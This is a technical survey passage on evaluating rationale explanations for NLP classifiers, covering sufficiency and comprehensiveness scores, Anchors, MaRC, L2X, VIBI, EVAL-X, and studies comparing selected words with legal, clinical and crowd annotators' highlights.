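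Sufficiency also depends heavily on the classifier. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network that was about as accurate as their recurrent one, but the subsets that were enough for one network were usually not enough for the other. General praise such as "delicious" or "very nice" was often enough for the convolutional network, while the recurrent network relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma". Keeping only the sentences that human annotators had marked for aroma preserved the recurrent network's prediction in some reviews but not in others.

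### From sampled texts to guarantees

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, relax the requirement that the prediction stay the same whatever the other words are. An anchor is a set of words that preserves the predicted label with high probability when the rest of the text changes at random. That probability is the anchor's precision, and the usual minimum is 0.95.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, worked out that the public software by default makes many copies of the text, keeps the anchor's words in every copy and replaces about half of the other words with the token "UNK", for unknown. They proved that this is equivalent to flipping a fair coin to decide whether to replace each word outside the anchor. The anchor's precision is the share of copies to which the classifier gives the original label. The software looks for the shortest anchor that is precise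 enough, because shorter anchors tend to occur in more documents. There are too many candidates to test them all, so each round of the search adds one more word to the best few candidates so far (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021).

In "great cast, great script", the anchor "cast" has a precision of 0.75 if we count a probability of 0.50 as not positive, because both "greats" disappear in a quarter of the copies. Either "great" has a precision of 1, so the software would return one of them. The default sampling only removes words, so no copy contains "not". It therefore can't test the effect of adding a negation, but it can detect one already in the text. For a restaurant review that calls the service "not bad", Lopardo and colleagues show the anchor "great, not, bad, fine", with a precision of 0.97. The original method replaced words with similar ones of the same part of speech,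 and the software can use BERT for replacements, so a different setting can give the same anchor a different precision.

Lopardo and colleagues proved that Anchors can leave out a word that a simple rule requires if that word is repeated often enough in the text. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" only if a text contains both "great" and "script", and a review has five "greats" and one "script". At least one "great" survives in 31 of 32 random copies, so "script" alone has a precision of 0.97, and Anchors accepts it as the complete anchor.

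Guaranteeing that a subset is sufficient requires a program that calculates every output the network could produce as the other inputs vary. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that scores its two classes 15 and 46 on the inputs 0, 1 and 1. They hold the second and third inputs at 1 and let the first range from 0 to 1. The first class can then score from 15 to 22 and the second from 46 to 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are provably sufficient.

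Checking whether a subset is sufficient is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The standard algorithm for finding a minimal subset tries to release each feature in turn, so it needs one check per feature. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by merging neurons that behave alike. They construct the smaller network so that any subset sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the resulting subset is too large, they restore some neurons and try again. They also tested subsets from heuristic methods and found that most were not sufficient in this strict sense.

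A minimal subset need not be the smallest one. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, point out that the number of checks needed to find the smallest can grow exponentially with the number of features. They avoid this for additive models, in which each feature contributes to the score separately. Their method calculates how far a change in each feature could push the score toward the other class, ranks the features by that amount and finds how many from the top of the list must stay fixed. But a purely additive model with one term per word can't represent important interactions in language, such as "not" reversing the effect of "great".

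Many of these methods keep the problem manageable by letting the free features change only within a small distance of their original values. When the features are word vectors, a small region around the vector for "cast" may contain no other word, so the guarantee would not cover replacing "cast" with any real word. If the region is large enough to include "not", few subsets short of the whole text may qualify as sufficient.

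### Optimizing a mask

Backward elimination and Anchors query the classifier and use only its outputs. MaRC, the method from *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, also uses its gradients. It gives every word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and mixes the word's vector with that of a padding token, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. At λ = 1 the word is intact, and at λ = 0 only padding is left. A second, complementary text has the proportions reversed. Leaving the classifier unchanged, MaRC adjusts the mask to minimize:

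−log p(kept text) + log p(complementary text) + α × (average λ)² + smoothness term

The first term rewards sufficiency and the second rewards comprehensiveness. The α term keeps the mask small. Each word's weight also spreads to its neighbors along a bell curve, and the last term rewards wider curves, so the selected words usually form a phrase or a passage.

Leaving smoothness aside, we can calculate the objective for the example with α = 1, where lower is better. With only the first and third terms, the objective is 0.105 + 0.04 = 0.145 for one "great" and 0.051 + 0.16 = 0.211 for the pair, so a single "great" is better. Including the second term lowers the objective only to 0.04 for one "great", because the other is still in the complementary text. It lowers the objective to −0.48 for the pair, so MaRC would keep both.

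The experiments on movie reviews are consistent with this. Without the second term, average comprehensiveness fell from 0.518 to 0.304, and token F1 against human highlights fell from 0.473 to 0.396. The full method had the highest token F1 of the ten post-hoc methods compared. Shapley value sampling did better on both ERASER scores, with a sufficiency of −0.015 against MaRC's 0.028 and a comprehensiveness of 0.728. This is unsurprising because it adds words in random order and credits each with the change it causes, which is close to what the scores measure. MaRC takes two to three minutes per text with BERT.

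### When several subsets are enough

Either of the two "greats" is enough by itself. An explanation that shows only one of them is true, but a reader may wrongly assume that the prediction would change without it.

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one particular disk and the processor fail together. Each is a minimal cause, and someone who wants to prevent the next outage needs to know all three. A method that favors short answers would return only the power supply. The procedure from Carter and colleagues returns several subsets that never overlap, so if it found the pair of disks, it could not also report the disk and the processor. Carter and colleagues chose disjoint subsets to keep the list short and the search computationally manageable.

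Tsui and colleagues train a network to propose many subsets at once and reward each proposal for what it adds to the others. On logic problems with known answers, the network recovered most of the minimal sets, while methods that scored each proposal separately found at most a quarter. They have not tried it on rationales for texts. The theory assumes that adding an element can never make a sufficient set insufficient, which fails for text when adding "not" turns "great" into "not great".

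A simpler test can at least show that a rationale contains more evidence than the prediction needs. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) delete a growing share of a rationale's words at random and measure how quickly its sufficiency and comprehensiveness fall. If the words duplicate one another, sufficiency falls slowly, because the remaining words still support the prediction, but comprehensiveness falls quickly, because the deleted words are now back in the rest of the text. If the words only work together, sufficiency falls quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. If many of the words are irrelevant, both fall slowly. Human highlights for movie reviews, single sentences from SST and personal attacks on Wikipedia were redundant. In MultiRC, where annotators had to mark several sentences that jointly answer a question, the words depended on one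 another.

### What counts as a good score

A sufficiency of 0.05 sounds good, but it would mean little if an empty text scored 0.06. Carton and colleagues therefore divide by the drop that an empty text causes:

normalized sufficiency = 1 − [p(x) − p(r)] / [p(x) − p(empty)]

normalized comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x∖r)] / [p(x) − p(empty)]

Normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness count negative drops as zero and are limited to values between 0 and 1. After normalization, higher is better for both. A rationale with only one "great" has a normalized sufficiency of 1 − 0.05/0.45, or 0.89, and a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. A rationale with both occurrences of "great" scores 1 on each measure.

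This correction matters most when a classifier has a default answer. Carton and colleagues' classifier for personal attacks predicted "no attack" even for an empty input. On a harmless comment in which annotators had highlighted nothing, the probability therefore dropped by only 0.029, which made the empty rationale look almost perfectly sufficient. After normalization, rationales for harmless comments were barely better than no words. On FEVER, a claim-checking dataset, human highlights had seemed much more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones. Normalization removed most of that difference, so the classifier's default answer probably explains it.

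Random selection is another useful baseline. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average sufficiency over rationales made from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and lower scores are better. On movie reviews, LIME scored 0.093, much better than the 0.330 from ranking words at random. On FEVER, attention weights did no better than random ranking, with both scoring 0.122.

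Neither correction makes scores comparable between classifiers. Carton and colleagues calculated the unnormalized sufficiency of the same human highlights for RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, and for much simpler models. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of six datasets the highlights were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest. The scores also kept changing within a single training run after accuracy had leveled off.

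### Texts unlike the training texts

A classifier trained on complete reviews has rarely processed an input like "great great". If its probability drops on such an input, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may behave unpredictably on fragments. Suppose it had given "great" alone a probability of only 0.70 because its training data contained no one-word reviews. The sufficiency score would then have been 0.25, even though "great" might carry nearly all the evidence the classifier uses in a normal sentence.

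*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. The experiments add a procedure that detects cut texts and changes the output only for them. On Evidence Inference, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's rationales from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. The classifier's F1 on full texts stayed at 58.2. A developer who tunes a system for these scores could unintentionally produce a milder version of the same effect.

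One reply is to retrain the model on the cut texts. Carton and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the highlighted words alone, so the cut texts were no longer unfamiliar. On four of six datasets, this model classified the cut texts more accurately than one trained on full texts, and the gain was large on e-SNLI. Some of the apparent insufficiency had therefore come from unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2019 that researchers remove the supposedly important features and train a new model each time.

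However, retraining shows only whether the words contain enough information for some classifier, and the new one may learn to use words that the original ignored. It is therefore a reasonable test of a dataset's highlights but a weak test of a post-hoc explanation.

We can also hide random words while training the classifier, so that it learns to predict from incomplete texts. We can then query the same model with and without the rationale. The scores describe only this model, so we can't transfer them to a classifier trained in the ordinary way. A typical rationale leaves out 80% or 90% of the words, so the training must include texts with that many words hidden.

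Replacing the removed words with a familiar filler takes less work. MaRC uses padding tokens because they appear in training next to texts of every label, and the classifier has therefore learned to ignore them. But padding normally comes at the end of a text, so a sentence with padding in the middle is still unusual.

Select-then-predict systems largely escape the problem, because their predictors train on rationales from the start. For them the unfamiliar input is the full text.

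### What the surrounding words do

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether a good sufficiency score means that a rationale is informative. They used six datasets with human-marked words, covering arguments, movie sentiment, hate speech, inference between sentences, grammatical phrases and names. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo models, with 110 to 160 million parameters, on each dataset. Deleting the words outside the rationale and masking them gave similar scores.

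If the score measured how informative a rationale is, models should do better on texts whose rationales are sufficient, and training with the rationales should help more on those texts. Kamp and colleagues trained with the rationales by adding a loss that pushed the model's attention toward the marked words. For each model, they compared the 10% of texts with the highest scores, where the rationale was least sufficient, with the 10% with the lowest.

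The result was mostly the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues had expected. On the dataset where BERT had gained most from the rationales, it was right 62 percentage points more often on the least sufficient group. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo and 9 for Pythia, while ModernBERT showed almost no difference. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the effect of the surrounding words and rename it "contextual impact". A high score means the other words helped the prediction, and a negative score means they interfered with it. In one example, the model rates a movie review as more positive when only "the greatest family-oriented" is left.

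Part of the pattern may arise because they calculate the score from the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted label. The score can't exceed the probability that the model gives the correct label on the full text. That probability might be only 0.10 when the model misclassifies the text and 0.95 when it classifies it correctly, so correct predictions will tend to have higher scores whatever the rationale is like. The broader point doesn't depend on this, since the score is by definition the difference that the words outside the rationale make. On e-SNLI, that difference was far larger for BERT than for the other three models, even though the texts and the highlights were the same.

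### Diminishing returns

Mutual information is a training objective as well as a definition, and Liu, Deng and colleagues argue that it stops guiding the selector too early. In the example, the first "great" lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.11, but the second lowers it by only another 0.05, so a length penalty of 0.06 per word would be enough to exclude the second.

They give two reasons. The function that turns a network's scores into probabilities flattens out near 1, so extra evidence hardly changes the output. Mutual information can also have diminishing returns of its own. Suppose two parts of a rationale, R₁ and R₂, together tell us no more about the label than the sum of what each tells us separately:

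I(Y; R₁, R₂) ≤ I(Y; R₁) + I(Y; R₂)

Subtracting I(Y; R₁) from both sides gives I(Y; R₂|R₁) ≤ I(Y; R₂). Once the selector has found R₁, R₂ adds no more information about Y than it would alone, and usually adds less. The assumption holds for two occurrences of "great", but not for every pair of words. "Not" gives little information about a review by itself, but it becomes very informative once we know that the next word is "bad".

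Liu, Deng and colleagues gave a trained predictor the human highlights from beer-aroma reviews, with some of the words replaced by random ones from the same review. The loss fell quickly until about 60% of the highlighted words were in place, then slowly. The norm (length) of the vector that the predictor computes from its input rose at an increasing rate as more of the highlighted words were kept.

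They therefore train the selector to maximize this norm, while the predictor still minimizes cross-entropy. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weights respond strongly in only some directions, so an input with features the network has learned produces a longer vector than an input without them. The table gives token F1 in percent, averaged over five seeds, with about 15% of the words selected.

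| Dataset | Mutual information | Norm | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The gains on appearance and cleanliness are much larger than the variation between seeds. On aroma, the basic method had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so its average is too uncertain for a firm conclusion. With BERT and about 10% of the words, the norm criterion reached 49.9% for appearance and 57.6% for aroma. The strongest earlier method in that comparison, from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, scored 39.0% and 49.1%.

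Whether diminishing returns are a defect depends on the rationale's purpose. If one "great" is enough to predict the label, a selector that stops there has found a sufficient rationale. However, the human highlights in these reviews are whole sentences, so selecting more of their words raises token F1. The norm criterion is better understood as a way to find more of the evidence, much like the complementary text in MaRC, and the norm's definition doesn't include the label or whether the selected words are enough to predict it.

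## Agreement with the model and agreement with people

Researchers evaluate rationales in three ways. Accuracy is how often the label predicted from the rationale matches the true label. Agreement with the model is how often that prediction matches the label the model gives to the full text. Plausibility is usually measured by how much the words in the rationale overlap with the words people highlighted.

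Agreement with the model's prediction, agreement with the correct label and overlap with a human highlight can differ on a single text. Suppose a negative review reads "great cast, wasted on a dull script", and a classifier wrongly labels it positive. Given only "great cast", the classifier again predicts positive. This rationale agrees with the model, but the label is wrong and the rationale shares no words with a human highlight of "wasted on a dull script". Given only "dull script", the classifier predicts negative. That label is correct and the token F1 against the human highlight is 0.57, but the rationale doesn't reproduce the positive prediction it should explain.

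Agreement with the model and agreement with people can also differ widely over a whole dataset. Suppose two binary classifiers each label 90 of 100 texts correctly. If they err on the same ten texts, they agree on all 100, because each text has only one wrong label. If they have no errors in common, they agree on only 80. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. For accuracies a and b that are both above one half, agreement can be anything from a + b − 1 to 1 − |a − b|. The same range applies when one classifier is given full texts and the other is given rationales, so equal accuracy doesn't show that the rationales reproduce the model's decisions.

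### Selectors that explain a fixed classifier

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a selector to explain a classifier that already exists. Their method, L2X, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains two further networks. A selector chooses k words from each text, and a predictor learns to reproduce the classifier's output from those words. Together they maximize:

E[ Σ P(y|X) × log g(y | M ⊙ X) ], summed over the labels y

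P(y|X) is the probability that the fixed classifier assigns to label y given the full text, and g is the probability that the predictor assigns to y given the rationale. L2X doesn't use the true label, so it can train on unlabelled texts. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes this as the post-hoc version of select-then-predict training, because the targets come from the classifier.

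Suppose the classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.95. The predictor's loss is 0.199 if it outputs 0.95, 0.215 if it outputs 0.90 and 0.240 if it outputs 0.99. The predictor therefore has to match the classifier's uncertainty as well as its label. These losses would be the same if the review's true label were negative.

Chen and colleagues derive the objective from the mutual information between the selected words and the classifier's output. They can't calculate this directly because they don't know the classifier's average output given only those words. They use the predictor's output in its place, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the predictor as a surrogate for the classifier and states that the information-theoretic interpretation holds only if two conditions are met. The classifier's output must equal the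 true probability of the label given the text, which rules out an overconfident classifier, and the surrogate's output must equal the true probability given the selected words.

During training, L2X makes k Gumbel-softmax draws over the words and takes the largest value at each position, so it selects fewer than k words if two draws pick the same word. After training, it keeps the k highest-scoring words. Selecting them takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME needs thousands of classifier runs for each text.

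Chen and colleagues tested L2X on IMDB movie reviews, which average 231 words, with a convolutional classifier that was about 90% accurate. They kept ten words per review and replaced the rest with zeros. The original classifier gave the reduced review the same label as the full review in 90.8% of cases. By the arithmetic above, the labels it gave the reduced reviews could have been correct for about 81% to 99% of reviews. A second classifier, given a single selected sentence, produced the same label as on the full review for 84% to 85% of reviews.

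They also asked people to judge the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten words alone. People's answers matched the classifier's label 84.4% of the time, slightly above the 83.3% that Chen and colleagues cite for people reading the original reviews. When people saw one sentence instead, their answers matched 77.4% of the time. These results show that the selected words usually convey the sentiment the classifier predicted. They are weaker evidence about the classifier's reasons, since people would interpret "boring" the same way even if the classifier had ignored it.

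Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, add a second term. Their method, VIBI, maximizes:

I(Z; Y) − β × I(X; Z)

Here Y is the classifier's output, Z the rationale and X the full text. The first term rewards words that carry information about the output, and the second penalizes rationales that retain too much information about the text. L2X corresponds to β = 0. Bang and colleagues argue that the penalty should favor "great, thought-provoking" over the repetitive "great, great". In practice, they replace the penalty with a measure of how far the selection probabilities are from a fixed distribution. This measure doesn't compare the meanings of words, so it can't directly penalize the second "great".

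The table shows the predictor's percentage agreement with the classifier being explained, a recurrent network, on IMDB reviews, from the best of three runs. Agreement was measured in two ways. In the first, the predictor received the smooth masks from training, which give unselected words small nonzero values. In the second, those values were exactly zero.

| What the selector keeps | L2X, smooth mask | L2X, exact mask | VIBI, smooth mask | VIBI, exact mask |
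|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 87.6 | 72.7 | 87.7 | 73.1 |
| Five words | 73.8 | 63.8 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| One run of five words | 75.9 | 60.1 | 76.4 | 63.2 |
| Three runs of five words | 83.3 | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.0 |

Agreement drops by 9 to 18 percentage points with exact masks, so a substantial part of the apparent agreement depended on traces of words outside the rationale. VIBI's advantage over L2X is small, and it reverses in the last row.

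Bang and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of correctly classified reviews from five words selected by VIBI, L2X or LIME. People's answers matched the classifier's most often with VIBI (44.7%), followed by L2X (35.6%) and LIME (33.8%). They could also answer "neutral", so random guessing would match a third of the time. L2X's result is far below the 84.4% that Chen and colleagues reported, but their test used twice as many words and a different classifier. Agreement scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, even for the same method.

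These selectors may also reveal little about the particular classifier. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) replaced the classifier's output in VIBI with the true label, and the selected features were similar or better. An accurate classifier gives most texts their true label, so the two targets differ mainly on its mistakes, where an explanation of the classifier would be most useful.

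### A judge trained on random masks

L2X and VIBI train the predictor jointly with the selector. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) argues that such a predictor is a poor test of the selection. The selector processes the whole input, so it can encode the label in which positions it keeps, and the predictor can learn to decode it. The paper proves that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a length penalty selects at most one feature. In a demonstration on images of handwritten digits, L2X selected one of 784 pixels, and its predictor classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

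Training a new model on the selected features doesn't solve this problem, because the new model can learn the same signal. Jethani and colleagues instead train a judge, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs. It maximizes:

E[ log q(y | R ⊙ X) ]

Each entry of the mask R is 1 with probability 0.5, regardless of the input or its label. The positions kept during training therefore carry no information about the label, and the judge has to learn what the visible features indicate. Training on random masks also makes masked inputs familiar to the judge, whereas they were unfamiliar to the original classifier in Chen and colleagues' test. After training, the researcher gives the judge the inputs masked by the selector.

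Jethani and colleagues used the same idea to build a selection method, REAL-X, in which the predictor trains on random masks while the selector learns to choose features from which the predictor can predict the label well. The table compares it with L2X and INVASE, another jointly trained method. The chest X-rays are either normal or show an enlarged heart, in almost equal numbers.

| Images | Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
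|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| Digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Digits | REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| Chest X-rays | REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Two radiologists also ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether their selections showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

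With joint training, the selector can also use information that it leaves out of the explanation. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal value might mean that heart imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk, while a normal value might mean that a chest X-ray is. A selector could use the troponin value to choose the scan and pass only that scan to the predictor. The prediction would be accurate, but the explanation would omit troponin. In artificial data with a feature of this kind, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases.

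These experiments didn't use text. Random masks of this kind would leave about 72 words of a 145-word review, so the judge would almost never train on an input as short as a 10% rationale unless the share of hidden words also varied.

EVAL-X also measures something different from L2X if it is trained on true labels. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* points out that EVAL-X's metrics assess how well a selection justifies the label more than how well it explains the model. To measure agreement with a particular classifier, a researcher would train the judge on that classifier's outputs instead. Even then, a good score doesn't rule out coded selections. The same paper describes two simple encoding schemes that achieve optimal EVAL-X scores.

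### When no full-text model exists

L2X and VIBI explain an existing model, so it is clear which model their rationales should agree with. When a selector and predictor are trained together on true labels, "agreement with the model" depends on what we call the model. *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of such a system as finding the evidence that best supports the true label.

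If "the model" means the whole system, agreement is 100% by definition, because the system takes in the full text but outputs only the label predicted from the rationale. We could instead give the full text to the predictor and compare the two labels. But the predictor was trained only on rationales, so the labels might differ just because the full text is unlike its training inputs.

Another option is to train a separate classifier on full texts. Agreement would then measure how often two independently trained models give the same label, but even a high score wouldn't make the rationale an explanation of the full-text model. Similar accuracy is no substitute for measuring agreement. FRESH's final classifier did almost as well as a full-text one on movie reviews, but we can't tell from that how often the two gave the same label to the same review. Some newer systems train a full-text predictor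 alongside the rationale predictor and penalize disagreement between them, so the comparison at least has a definite meaning.

### What legal experts made of the selected words

Rationales can score well against the model even when people find them useless. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They built a new dataset because earlier ones had labelled many inadmissible cases as non-violations. Their experiments used 1,573 cases of each outcome. LEGAL-BERT, a BERT model pretrained on legal text, reached an F1 of 0.77 after fine-tuning.

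They explained its predictions with two post-hoc methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC optimizes a mask for each text. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and several rationale lengths, and keeps the combination that selects the words whose removal changes the classifier's output most. Namazov and colleagues adapted ISR to select multiple passages of at least five tokens. The table includes random selection and attention weights for comparison. Higher values are better in every column.

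| Method | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | F1 on true labels from the rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

MaRC preserved the classifier's confidence in its original prediction better than any other method. But its rationales gave a much lower F1 on the true labels than rationales from attention weights, even though the latter barely beat random selection on normalized sufficiency. Some of MaRC's lead may come from rationale length, which Namazov and colleagues did not hold constant in these scores.

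The human evaluation covered ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One legal expert read the facts of each case, knowing which article the Court had found violated, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert then saw only the selected passages from each source and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's rationales failed both criteria in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

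Many of the selections were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. The first expert mostly marked whole paragraphs or long continuous passages, which preserved the order of events. The expert's passages totaled 3,959 tokens, fewer than MaRC's 5,183, but the second expert found them far more sufficient.

With ten cases judged by one expert, the exact failure rates are uncertain, but the fragments are hard to defend as legal reasons. They may still explain the classifier accurately. If LEGAL-BERT relied on section numbers and pieces of dates, a faithful method should reveal that, and the expert's complaint would be about the classifier. Otherwise, the complaint would be about the explanation method. The expert couldn't tell which was true by reading the passages.

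### Which people?

Comparing rationales with human highlights also assumes there is a human answer to compare with. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this assumption in two collections of social media posts. HateXplain has about 20,000 English posts, each labelled by three annotators as normal, offensive or hate speech. HateBRXplain has 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, labelled by two experts as offensive or not.

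They report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators agree perfectly. For labels it was 0.42 in English and 0.75 in Portuguese, and for highlighted words it was 0.49 and 0.62. The overlap between two annotators' highlights, calculated as the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked, averaged 0.35 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese. For a single pair of highlights, an overlap of 0.35 equals a token F1 of 0.52.

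One of their examples shows what happens when researchers combine such highlights by majority vote. Three annotators read a post attacking supporters of immigration. Two called it hate speech and highlighted six and five words respectively. The third called it merely offensive and highlighted eight, including "idiot", "refugees" and "culture", which neither of the others had marked. The majority vote keeps six words and drops those three. Measured against the six words, the annotators' token F1 scores are 1.00, 0.91 and 0.71, with the lowest going to the annotator who chose a different label. A model that reproduced this annotator's reasoning perfectly would also score 0.71.

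Muscato and colleagues therefore also trained models on the share of annotators who marked each word, and on the union of everyone's highlights. No version was best on every measure. On HateXplain, the model trained on annotator shares had the highest token F1, 0.681. On HateBRXplain, a model trained on majority highlights scored highest, at 0.745. They used a fixed random seed, so small differences between versions may not be reliable.

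### Highlights that are convincing but dispensable

Agreement among experts wouldn't show that a classifier needs the words they highlight. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* on 128,649 pathology reports, which they classified by the site in the body where the cancer began. Specialists had highlighted 99,125 passages as evidence for the correct site, out of 69 possible sites. The highlights come from quality control of an automated system. When specialists disagreed with the system's answer, they supplied the correct site and the text that supported it. A passage averaged 14 words, about 4% of its report.

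They trained one model on the highlighted passages alone, another on the reports with those passages removed, and a third on the full reports. They did this with two versions of Clinical Longformer, a transformer for long medical texts. The second version had an extra attention mechanism for phrases. The table gives accuracy on full test reports.

| Training text | Standard version | With phrase attention |
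|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages only | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Reports without those passages | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Full reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |

The first row probably understates how informative the highlights are, because those models trained on passages of a few words but had to classify reports of several hundred. The second row is stronger evidence. Removing the passages the specialists highlighted from the training reports barely reduced accuracy, so the rest of a report evidently contains enough information to learn from. The missing passages mattered more for rare cancers. With phrase attention, macro-F1, which gives every cancer site equal weight, was 0.579 without the passages and 0.597 with them.

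Adding 96,679 highlighted passages to the training data raised the standard version's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of new reports raised it to 90.3%.

Metzner and colleagues then checked whether the words that received the most attention in each model were the ones specialists had highlighted. The overlap was highest after training on reports and highlights together and lowest after training on highlights alone. A model trained only on short, relevant passages has not been trained to find them in a long report.

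### Highlights from prompted language models

After a language model classifies a text, we can also ask it to highlight the evidence for its answer. These highlights are a post-hoc explanation, and nothing ensures that the highlighted words determined the answer. We can compare them with human highlights, but we also need to test the model by giving it the highlighted words alone in a new prompt, and then the text without them.

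Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, took a similar approach, using evidence that experts had defined. They used investigators' reports to predict whether a death was an overdose. They asked three language models whether each sentence was evidence for features such as injection equipment at the scene, and took the majority answer. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce these choices, and further models to predict the outcome from the sentences it selected.

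No human highlights were available, so the comparison with people concerns the features. In about 75% of cases, all the extracted features matched those experts recorded. This is encouraging, although a system can identify the right feature from a sentence that an expert wouldn't have chosen.

The table gives macro-F1 for predicting an overdose with two fine-tuned language models of about 8 billion parameters.

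| Input | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Selected sentences | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Both | 0.829 | 0.831 |

Qwen3 was about as accurate on the selected sentences (78.6%) as on the full reports (78.9%). It was considerably more accurate with both, perhaps because the selection draws attention to evidence in the report that the model would otherwise miss. But these scores compare predictions with the true outcome, so the predictions from selected sentences and from full reports could agree on anything from 57.5% to 99.7% of cases. The sentences were also selected by other models, which had looked for evidence of the experts' features. The experiment therefore shows that language models can find useful evidence, but doesn't test whether they can identify the basis of their own decisions.

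Namazov and colleagues also tried language models as substitutes for the legal expert who judged the rationales. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters did best at judging whether a rationale was sufficient, with a kappa of 0.40. The test used only 30 sets of passages, however, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma-2 scored −0.03 without examples and about 0.20 with them. These are older open models, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

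### Why a higher token F1 doesn't show faithfulness

Treating overlap with human highlights as evidence about the model rests on an assumption about which words the classifier uses. Annotators highlight the words that determine the label, and an accurate classifier is assumed to have learned to use those words too. If so, a rationale with a higher token F1 against the highlights would be more faithful, because it would be closer to what the classifier used.

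A text often contains more than one adequate set of evidence. The pathology models learned to classify reports almost as well without the passages that specialists had chosen. An accurate classifier may rely on other words, including ones that only happen to correlate with the label.

Token F1 is also calculated entirely from the rationale and the human highlights. A method that always selects exactly what an annotator would, without using the classifier, has a token F1 of 1. If we replaced the classifier with one that uses only the last word of each review, the score would still be 1, although the explanation would now be wrong for almost every text. A judge or a patient would have no reason to doubt an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that such an explanation may be the worst case when it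 carries legal consequences.

The results of Muscato and colleagues give the argument only limited support, because all the models they list had trained on human highlights. Across the nine Portuguese models, the ranking by token F1 has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by sufficiency and 0.73 with the ranking by comprehensiveness (1 would mean identical rankings). Across the ten English models, the correlation is 0.85 for sufficiency but only 0.15 for comprehensiveness. Many of the models learned to direct their attention toward the highlighted words. Training on highlights can make a model both rely more on those words and match people better, so we can't expect the same relationship in a classifier that has never had access to highlights.

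Token F1 is more useful for a select-then-predict system, which is meant to find evidence for the true label. A high score shows that the system found evidence people accept, although they may accept other evidence too.

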